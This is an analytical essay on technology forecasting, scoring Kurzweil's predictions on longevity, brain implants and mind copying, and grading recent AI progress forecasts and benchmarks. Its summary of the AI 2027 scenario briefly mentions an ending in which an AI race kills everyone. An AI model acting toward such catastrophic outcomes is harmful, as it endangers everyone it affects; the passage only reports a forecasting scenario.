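AI has already shortened the first stage of drug development. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a biological target for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and to design a drug against it, and had a candidate in about 18 months. In 2025 researchers published the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by about 20 in those on a placebo. The result is promising, but it took about six years from the start of the project, and larger trials were still to come.

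New drugs typically take around ten years to get from their first human trial to approval, and about nine in ten fail. A successful drug that entered trials in December 2026 would reach patients around 2036. Escape velocity by 2032 would therefore have to come from medicines already in human trials, or from much shorter trials. According to Ynetnews, most work on ageing is still in cells, animals or preliminary human studies, and often targets a single disease.

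Treatments for ageing are especially slow to test. The planned TAME trial would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years to find out whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays age-related disease. Even if all of them had enrolled by January 2027, the trial would end after Kurzweil's date.

In the SELECT trial, the weight-loss drug semaglutide cut deaths by 19 percent over about 3.3 years among people who were overweight and had heart disease. Two years of progress at de Grey's rate would also cut death rates by 19 percent. To keep up that rate, medicine would need an equally large success every two years, and each would have to benefit nearly everyone and add to the effects of the others.

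Kurzweil's answer is to replace trials with simulations. He expects that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce some key safety and efficacy data in hours instead of years. Simulated trials could include far more patients than real ones, and getting a good drug to people earlier would save lives. But regulators will first want to know whether a simulator is accurate. They can check it against past trials of familiar drugs, but there are no such trials for a drug that slows ageing in a new way.

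In remarks reproduced in *Ray Kurzweil: 2022-2025 Updates*, Kurzweil said that diligent people now gain up to four months of life expectancy a year. That is less than the half-year he claimed for everyone in 2001, so his figures show no exponential growth since then. To get from four months in 2025 to twelve in 2032, the gain would have to double every 4.4 years and reach about six and a half months in 2028. A test would have to define "diligent" people in advance, because nobody publishes a life table for them and they already live longer than average.

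National death rates are easier to check. Kurzweil's forecast would be broadly on schedule if, by the end of 2035, death rates between the ages of 60 and 90 had fallen by 10 percent a year for three years running in some large country. Requiring three years would rule out a rebound from an epidemic. A probability of about 1 percent seems reasonable for such a fall. Slower progress, such as Amodei's "compressed century" would bring, is much more likely. An earlier sign could come from mice. De Grey proposed taking mice that had lived two-thirds of their normal lifespan and tripling the time they had left, so that animals that usually live three years would live five. In 2004 he gave this a high probability within ten years if the research received perhaps $100 million a year.

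### Connecting brains to computers

Kurzweil's date for merging people with machines has hardly changed since 2001, when he expected nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's blood vessels, by around 2030. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he said that devices the size of blood cells would connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s and extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. He repeated the date at MIT in 2025, but now described the robots as the size of molecules. The deadline for the forecast is the end of 2039.

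The best-known brain implant of 2026 comes from Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016. A surgeon removes a small disc of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Software translates the activity of nearby neurons into commands. Vance's *The Merge* tells the story of the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and received his implant in January 2024. It lets him move a cursor, browse the web and play chess by thought. Another patient, who has the nerve disease ALS, uses his to type.

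By November 2026 Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the kind companies use to seek approval. The implant remains investigational, according to Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. Other groups have restored speech. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man with ALS, using 256 electrodes, could talk through a computer at about 32 words a minute with about 97 percent of the words correct.

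These are major gains for people who can't move or speak, but healthy people talk at about 150 words a minute and have little reason to undergo brain surgery. The implants mostly read signals, while a merger would also require writing information into the brain. Cochlear implants have done this for hearing for decades, with only about two dozen electrodes, but no device yet puts a thought or a fact into anyone's mind.

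Whether progress looks exponential depends on what one counts. The number of Neuralink patients grew from one to 30 in 34 months, doubling about every seven months, and at that pace a billion people would have the company's implants by 2041. But growth from a single patient is almost no guide to the long run. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once is a better one. The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that this number had doubled about every 7.4 years since the 1950s.

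Arbaugh's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. One electrode per neuron would take 26 more doublings, or nearly two centuries at the historical pace. For that to happen by the end of 2039, the number of electrodes would have to double every six months. A useful merger might need far fewer, but even a million electrodes would take ten doublings, or one every 16 months to meet the same deadline.

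The work closest to Kurzweil's idea is at Subsense, a start-up he joined as an adviser in September 2026. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, describes its plan to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose and control them with magnetic coils in a cap. The cap on display was a mock-up, and the company is still experimenting on mice. If trials take ten years, such a device would have to enter human testing by about 2029 to be available before 2040. The chance that healthy people can buy one by then looks like a few percent. Kurzweil sometimes calls phones "brain extenders", but counting them as a merger would redefine the forecast to make it come true.

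### Copying a mind

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that copying a mind would require a scanner to record the position and contents of every neuron, all the connections between neurons, and the concentrations of the chemicals that carry signals across them. He estimated that this data would take up thousands of trillions of bytes, and he expected complete maps of the human brain between 2021 and 2030. Researchers have so far mapped much smaller brains and fragments of larger ones.

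| Wiring map | Published | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 |
| Fruit fly larva, whole brain | 2023 | 3,016 |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | About 139,000 |
| Human cortex, about 1 cubic millimetre | 2024 | About 16,000 |
| Mouse visual cortex, about 1 cubic millimetre | 2025 | About 84,000 |

The number of neurons in the largest complete brain map doubled about every 4.3 years between the worm map and the adult fly map. A human brain has 620,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, or 19 more doublings, which would take until the early 2100s at that pace. Three complete maps are too few to establish an exponential trend, and AI now traces most of the wiring, so the pace may be increasing. But people still spent about 33 person-years correcting the fly map, and at the same effort per neuron, correcting a human map would take about 20 million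 person-years.

The images of the human sample took up 1.4 million billion bytes, about as much as Kurzweil allowed for an entire mind. A finished map needs much less storage than the raw images, but it leaves out things Kurzweil wanted to measure, such as chemical concentrations. Researchers have had a map of the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't use it to reproduce all the worm's behaviour. Results from the fly are more encouraging, since a simple model built from its wiring correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming.

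Today's method also requires cutting the brain into very thin slices, so it can't back up a living person. Kurzweil originally wanted nanobots to scan the brain from inside. In his 2024 version, the digital part of a merged mind becomes powerful enough to model the biological part. In both versions, the merger has to happen before the back-up. To reach a complete map of a human brain by 2045, the largest brain map would have to double in size every 13 months from 2024. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would be mapped by about 2034. A convincing demonstration of a back-up would also need a simulated mouse that remembered a maze the original mouse had learned.

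A brain scan couldn't show whether a perfect copy of someone would be the same person. Kurzweil compares a person to the pattern water makes as it flows past rocks, which persists although the water is always changing, so that whatever preserves the pattern preserves the person. But he says that if someone copied him in his sleep and then told him his old brain was no longer needed, he would object that he was still there. Yet replacing his neurons one at a time would lead to the same result, without he or his friends ever noticing that he had gone. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that identity matters less than people think, and that continuity of memory and character, which more than one future person could have, matters more. Others hold that a copy is a new person with someone else's memories. The answer doesn't affect when copying might become possible, but it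 matters a great deal to whether people who hope to escape death should want it.

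## Scoring a futurist's record

Kurzweil has made more dated forecasts than almost any other believer in rapid technological change, so his record is unusually easy to check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and the first two of those years have passed. By his own count, 86 percent of his forecasts for 2009 were right. Others who graded his forecasts arrived at figures between 7 and 42 percent.

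### Six scores for one forecaster

In his 2010 review, Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 and graded 115 of them "correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 "partially correct" and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total. In January that year, he had counted only 108 predictions and put 102 of them, or 94 percent, in those two groups. The science journalist John Rennie reports the earlier tally in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010).

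Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the same forecasts into 172 statements. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) he asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Only one volunteer graded all 172. Of all the grades, 42 percent were "true" or "weakly true" and 46 percent "false" or "weakly false". For a second group of volunteers, organized separately, the figures were 30 and 57 percent.

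Armstrong later had 34 volunteers grade 105 statements about 2019. This time about 24 percent of the grades were on the true side and 65 percent on the false side. The volunteers all agreed on just five statements, which they judged false. Most of the five were about virtual reality. Kurzweil had expected, for example, that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available.

The lowest score comes from a strict reviewer who found 59 predictions clear enough to grade in Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions and judged four of them correct.

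| Who graded | What they graded | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% |
| Second volunteer group | The same statements | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% |
| Strict reviewer | 59 predictions, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | 7% |

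The volunteers' percentages are shares of grades, not of predictions. If two-thirds of the graders call a statement true and one-third call it false, its average grade is only "weakly true". Averaging the 2019 grades for each statement puts just 3 of the 105 closest to "true" and 32 closest to "false".

### Three predictions under three rules

Armstrong graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself before he recruited volunteers. The next table compares some of his grades with Kurzweil's. In the last column, a prediction counts as true only if every part of it had come true by the end of 2009.

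| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil | Armstrong | Every part must hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cables are disappearing, and mice, microphones, displays, printers and keyboards connect by short-range wireless | Correct | Weakly true | False |
| People create most text by dictation, and the software is far more accurate than human transcribers | Partially correct | False | False |
| Cheap palm-sized machines read books, signs and displays aloud to blind people | Correct | True | Disputed |

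Kurzweil defends the forecast about cables by pointing out that "disappearing" doesn't mean "disappeared". He is right about the word, but almost every display in 2009 still had a cable. The disagreement about reading machines is partly factual. Kurzweil says his company's device could read signs and cash-machine displays, while Armstrong thought such products mostly couldn't, at least in a form blind people could use.

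Combining several claims in one prediction sharply lowers a forecaster's score if the grader requires every claim to be right. If each prediction contains three independent claims, and the forecaster has a 60 percent chance of being right about each, the forecaster will score about 60 percent when the grader counts claims separately but only about 22 percent when the grader counts whole predictions. Wikipedia's list combines many of Kurzweil's claims, which helps to explain the 7 percent.

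Splitting predictions can also inflate a forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, which gives the forecast 50 percent even though its only interesting part failed. Kurzweil also counted translating telephones twice. He graded one entry "correct" and the other "essentially correct", citing the same iPhone app, Jibbigo, for both.

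"Essentially correct" attracts the most ridicule, but giving Kurzweil no credit for those 12 predictions only lowers his score from 86 to 78 percent. He explains the category with a bet he made in 2002 against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who doubted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge talks to a person and a machine in writing and has to tell which is which. If a computer first passed in 2033, Kurzweil says, he would lose the money, but his vision of the future would have been far closer to the truth than Kapor's. That is reasonable if Kapor thinks machines are centuries away from passing. But Kurzweil also says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and by that standard four years can be a serious error.

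Partial credit can change a score by a similar amount. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among those it made from 2018 to 2025. Its score is 48 percent if only full hits count and 57 percent if partial hits earn half a point.

Most of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' comes from the predictions he called fully correct, often because a word such as "common" can be read in different ways. He said three-dimensional chips were in common use in 2009. Rennie cites a market survey that expected them to make up about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, but only about 6 percent of the market for other chips. Kurzweil also said people typically had at least a dozen computers on or around them, and reached nearly a dozen by counting the processors inside phones, printers and headsets. Rennie objects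 that Kurzweil accuses his critics of reading him too literally, yet relies on his exact wording when it helps him.

The volunteers may have erred in the other direction. A reader of Armstrong's results suggested that some of them didn't know which new products existed, and that Kurzweil overestimated how many people used them. Some statements were too obscure to grade. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, which invited people to join the second round, quotes a sentence about employees' "own learning and skill acquisition" and asks what Kurzweil was talking about.

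The volunteers' range of 30 to 42 percent is the best available estimate of the 2009 forecasts' accuracy. They graded the whole set, had no reputation at stake and gave some credit for coming close. The 7 percent figure comes from a stricter test of a different list.

### What he got right

In the late 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Even Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, got the date wrong when they predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would do this within ten years. Kurzweil had a better basis for his date, because chess programs' ratings had been climbing for years while those of the best human players had hardly moved. The ratings also measured the ability he was forecasting, so he didn't have to guess how computing power would translate into good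 chess.

Kurzweil's admirers often cite his forecast of a worldwide network that would give people access to libraries, databases and each other. About 2 million people had internet access in 1990, and 124 million had it by 2000. But Rennie points out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up phone numbers, buy train tickets and chat with strangers. In the United States, 40 online services had about 750,000 customers. Kurzweil was right that such networks would spread, which many people doubted at the time, but he was extrapolating from networks that already existed.

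Several of Kurzweil's forecasts about software came true late. A reader who returned to *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 noted that live captions, speech recognition and everyday machine translation had become good only in the previous few years, and that no one would have expected this from trends in the methods of 1999. Kurzweil had also expected "massively parallel neural nets" to be in wide use by 2019, and they were, but he named genetic algorithms in the same sentence, so a strict grader would mark the forecast wrong. He did much worse on hardware and biology. For example, he had expected computers to use carbon nanotubes by 2019, but they still ran on silicon.

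Kurzweil's successful predictions include a pocket reading machine for blind people, but his own company brought one to market in 2008. Building such a product is more useful than forecasting it, but is weak evidence that he can predict what other people will do.

### How much one good date proves

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is human-level AI by 2029. He has kept to that year since 1999, although the researchers surveyed in 2016 gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task only by 2061. With Hassabis and others now expecting AGI around 2028 or 2029, Kurzweil's date looks much better than it did ten years ago. However, it was never as unusual as people sometimes suggest. Vinge had already named 2005 to 2030. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the two most popular answers to when a computer would pass the Turing test were in 25 years,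 which would be 2031, and in 50 years, according to Kurzweil's own review.

The date could also prove right for partly the wrong reason. In 2010 Kurzweil still expected brain research to supply the software, and he thought researchers would be able to simulate a whole brain by about 2029. Today's leading systems instead learned from huge amounts of text and other data, though he was right that growing computing power would matter a great deal.

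If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, though, a forecast of that date would still have been right partly by luck, because many people have published dates. If 30 people each name a year at random from a span of 90 years, each has a 5.6 percent chance of landing within two years of the right answer. The chance that at least one of them does so is 82 percent, even if none of them has any skill at forecasting.

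A good date should still raise our opinion of the person who gave it:

1. Suppose one in ten such forecasters has real skill, and skill gives a 30 percent chance of landing within two years.
2. Out of 1,000 forecasters, 100 are skilled, and 30 of those get the date right.
3. The other 900 guess, and 50 of them get it right.
4. Of the 80 who are right, 30 are skilled, or about 38 percent.

One hit therefore raises the chance that a forecaster is skilled from 10 to 38 percent, but only if we chose the forecaster before the result was known. If we choose someone because they turned out to be right, as people tend to do with prophets, the hit is much weaker evidence of skill. Kurzweil's record on other subjects also counts, including his prediction of longer lives, whose date he has repeatedly postponed.

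### Other people's long-range forecasts

The strict reviewer who gave Kurzweil 7 percent graded other people on Wikipedia's list of futurists the same way. The physicist Michio Kaku scored about 3 percent on the first part of a 1997 book, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10 percent on a 1998 book. Predictions by Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, and John Naisbitt, who wrote *Megatrends*, were mostly too vague to grade. The physicist Gerard O'Neill had expected many space colonies by about 2010.

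Pessimists did no better. Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. When this didn't happen, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

For comparison, the reviewer looked at people with better records. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions about the industry right. In internal memos of the 1990s, Microsoft staff foresaw that the web browser would become a platform to rival Windows. These forecasters knew one field in detail and studied their own mistakes. The futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth or quantum physics, to subjects they knew only slightly. This fits the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings on political forecasting. But the reviewer chose the better forecasters from memory, because they had done well, and most of Yegge's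 predictions covered only five to ten years. The comparison makes it plausible that expertise helps, but doesn't measure how much.

Caplan, the economist who bet against explosive growth, had won all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly takes the cautious side against people with bold opinions, and he made one bet at odds of 100 to 1. He was also somewhat lucky to win his 2008 bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, because Britain left on 31 January 2020. A perfect record of this kind shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but a person can achieve it without ever foreseeing a major change.

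In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes how eight experts later rated these forecasts on a scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?" About 45 percent passed. Three of the four best-rated forecasts concerned computers or communications. The worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

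Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. If that means they gave each innovation a chance of about 92 percent, their Brier score is 0.47, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50 percent" every time. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading but rejects it because the book gives a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, so those on the main list must have had chances above 83 percent. He concludes that the forecasts were overconfident, but not that they were poor. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so we can't tell whether getting 45 percent right was better or worse than an informed person would have done.

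Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, scored the non-fiction predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. *The track record of futurists seems fine* says that the three had thought hard about technology and were not famous merely for having been right, which avoids the selection problem in the comparison with Yegge. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

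That verdict depends on how graders treat near misses and vague statements. With 40 hits, 40 misses and 20 near misses, a writer scores 50 percent if the grader drops the near misses and 40 percent if the grader counts them as wrong. Arb's graders accepted as right a statement that computers "may well" help human creativity, which no event could have contradicted.

Armstrong and Sotala describe two kinds of AI prediction that have no date to check: plans, which say that a certain method will work if someone tries it, and claims about the whole field, such as that AI needs a new theory of knowledge. In 2012 they found that more than a third of dated predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and that experts' dates were much like non-experts'. Kurzweil compares rather well with these forecasters, because he chose a date thirty years away and hasn't moved it since.

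*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases in detail and includes sceptics. One is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued in the 1960s that the AI methods of the day would soon stall. They did, and by the same rules he deserves credit, although it doesn't follow that other methods would stall too.

### A score that allows for difficulty

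Chance is too easy a standard for forecasts, because nobody makes them by stringing words together at random. Armstrong uses this standard in calling even a 30 percent success rate much better than chance. A better baseline is the probability that an informed person would have given each prediction at the time, which a survey or betting market sometimes recorded. One of Armstrong's readers remembered reading Kurzweil's book as a high-school student around 1999 and marking in the margins which predictions seemed believable. A few dozen copies marked this way would make an excellent baseline. Without such records, the grader has to estimate the probability from what existed at the time, as Rennie did with Minitel.

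A fair scoring procedure could run as follows:

1. Choose the list before looking at results. Take every dated forecast in a book, or a random sample.
2. Separate claims that could come true independently. Treat those that stand or fall together as one.
3. Fix the meaning of words like "common", perhaps as a quarter of households, and fix the deadline.
4. Write down the forecaster's probability and the baseline probability.
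5. Give the statements to several judges who don't know who made them. Show half the judges the opposite statement ("cables are not disappearing"), since people tend to agree with whatever they read.
6. For each forecast, subtract the forecaster's squared error from the baseline's. A positive result means the forecaster beat the baseline.

Kurzweil rarely gives probabilities, but the accuracy he claims, 86 percent, can stand in for one. The baselines in this example are rough guesses:

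| Forecast | Baseline | Outcome | Baseline's error | Kurzweil's error | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer beats the chess champion by 1998 | 40% | Happened | 0.36 | 0.02 | +0.34 |
| Portable computers much lighter and thinner by 2009 | 98% | Happened | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| An underclass still exists in 2019 | 95% | Happened | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| People create most text by dictation in 2009 | 15% | Did not happen | 0.02 | 0.74 | −0.72 |

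The average score is about −0.10, even though three of the four forecasts came true. The two easy forecasts scored zero, and the confident miss lost twice as many points as the chess forecast gained. These four only illustrate the arithmetic, and a real assessment would need the whole list.

Sceptics can score just as badly. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said in 2007 that there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share. If the baseline forecast was 30 percent and Ballmer's was 1 percent, his score is 0.49 − 0.98, or −0.49.

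Under this method, a bold forecaster beats the baseline over many similar forecasts if the share that come true is above the midpoint between the baseline and the stated probability. With a 20 percent baseline, someone who claims 86 percent has to be right more than 53 percent of the time, while someone who claims 50 percent has to be right more than 35 percent of the time. If Kurzweil's bold forecasts for 2009 had come true 42 percent of the time, the volunteers' figure for his forecasts overall, they would have beaten that baseline at a stated probability of 50 percent but not at 86. The volunteers' figure includes easy forecasts, so his success rate on the bold ones was probably lower.

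His next forecast is therefore worth considering, but with reduced confidence. His record suggests a starting probability of around 35 percent for a clear statement about technology ten years ahead, and around 20 to 25 percent for one twenty years ahead. The starting probability should be somewhat higher for forecasts about software, and a good deal lower for those about medicine, virtual reality or nanotechnology.

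## Scoring recent forecasts of AI progress

Kurzweil rarely gave probabilities, so his graders had to supply them. Since 2022, several groups have collected forecasts of AI progress with probabilities and deadlines. Enough of those deadlines have passed to compare the accuracy of people who expected fast progress with that of those who expected slow progress.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Four of these concerned AI test results, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

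| AI result | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
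| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent scored 0.95 on the Brier scale and the experts' 8.6 percent scored 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50 percent would have scored. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four have the same cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so together they provide little more evidence than one result would. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, where expecting little change is usually right.

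Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts were also more optimistic about green technology, but there their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' 0.32 million.

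Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

A straight line also predicted fairly well when AI systems would forecast as accurately as people. In October 2025 the institute extended the trend on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill, and expected AI to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 it reported probable parity in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The forecasting platform Metaculus, which uses different questions, puts parity later. According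 to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), its professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems in May, and the platform's own straight-line trend has AI catching up with them around June 2027.

The tournament's organizers had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose views on long-run dangers to trust, but it had almost no correlation with the risks that people gave for 2100. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with more weight given to the people who do well. That should help with forecasts for 2028, but the same paper calls extending the method to distant questions an open problem. The tournament's next big test comes in 2030, when one question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance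 and experts 9 percent.

### The expert panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asked the disputed question about "rapid" progress discussed earlier, began its surveys in 2025 with 339 experts. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and only one had been solved at the time of the survey. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30 percent, and another quarter put it above 81 percent.

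Little more than a year later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026)). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, followed in November.

Yet the panel's question is still open, because it depends on a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes. The superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. In the one earlier case, seven years passed between publication and the announcement. Mayland therefore gave probabilities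 of only 2 percent for the end of 2027, 40 percent for 2030 and 80 percent for 2040.

The 2027 version will almost certainly resolve to "no", so someone who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics will score as well on it as Mayland, whose forecast was based on the rules. The 2030 version could go either way. The median panelist gave it about 20 percent, which gives a Brier score of 0.64 if the Clay Institute acts in time and 0.04 if it doesn't. Anyone using these scores to judge who understood AI should also read the written reasons.

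In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel about AGI, using its own demanding definition. It reports a median date of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panelist considered 80 percent likely. Multiplying the medians gives only an approximate result, but it suggests that the experts see about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050.

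The same survey covered METR's time horizons at 80 percent reliability. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so most of the growth expected by the end of the year had occurred within 18 days.

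Experts also expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon at 80 percent success by 2030, and superforecasters expected it by 2028. Mythos Preview's horizon at 50 percent success was about five times its horizon at 80 percent. If that ratio still holds, November's 50 percent reading of roughly 40 hours implies an 80 percent horizon of nearly eight hours in 2026. METR had to estimate most of the human times behind that reading, so the milestone has only probably been reached. AGI as the panel defines it requires much more than software skill, so this error doesn't directly show that the 2050 date is wrong. But forecasters whose dates for the measurable part were years too late have probably set the AGI date too late as well.

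The experts have changed their minds only a little. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, their average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### A survey of people who expected fast progress

In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If enthusiasm leads people to overestimate the pace of progress, this group should have overestimated it.

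| Measure at the end of 2025 | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert level = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
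| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

On the five benchmarks, the median forecast was too high once, too low twice and almost exactly right twice. That is impressive, although some respondents saw newer results than others. OpenAI announced its o3 model at about the time the survey opened, and the model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent. The organizers added the new figures several weeks later. Respondents who believed in human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

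The large error was in the revenue forecasts, which were too low partly because the starting figure given for OpenAI dated from August 2024. The correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even that figure would not have fully fixed the error, because many respondents, though enthusiastic about AI, assumed that revenue would only double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, but actual revenue grew 4.8-fold.

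They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for biological and similar weapons from "medium" to "high", and it did. A question about the rating for persuasion had no result, because OpenAI dropped the category. Any question that relies on a developer's own ratings has this weakness, because the company being forecast controls the source.

### How *AI 2027* turns a story into a speed

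In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine an American company, OpenBrain, where AI takes over all the programming early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of the year. The story has two endings, a negotiated slowdown and a race that kills everyone. The authors later stressed that 2027 was their most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can differ widely. If someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, 2027 is the most likely year even though AGI will probably arrive in a different one.

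The story *AI 2027* includes many specific numbers and dates so that it could be checked later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of real events against the story, where 1 means that events keep up with the story and 0.5 means that they move half as fast. In the simplest case, the pace is the time the story allowed for a step divided by the time the step took. In the story, a leading AI company was worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so the pace was about a third.

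In February 2026 the project put the overall pace at roughly 65 percent. It then stretched the calendar:

1. In the story, AI takes over programming around January 2027, 21 months after publication.
2. At 65 percent of the pace, that takes 32 months and happens in December 2027.
3. Superintelligence comes 32 months after publication in the story, so it takes 49 months and arrives in May 2029.

The project expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved both dates back again, to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

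The 65 percent is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5 percent. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the forecast's model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

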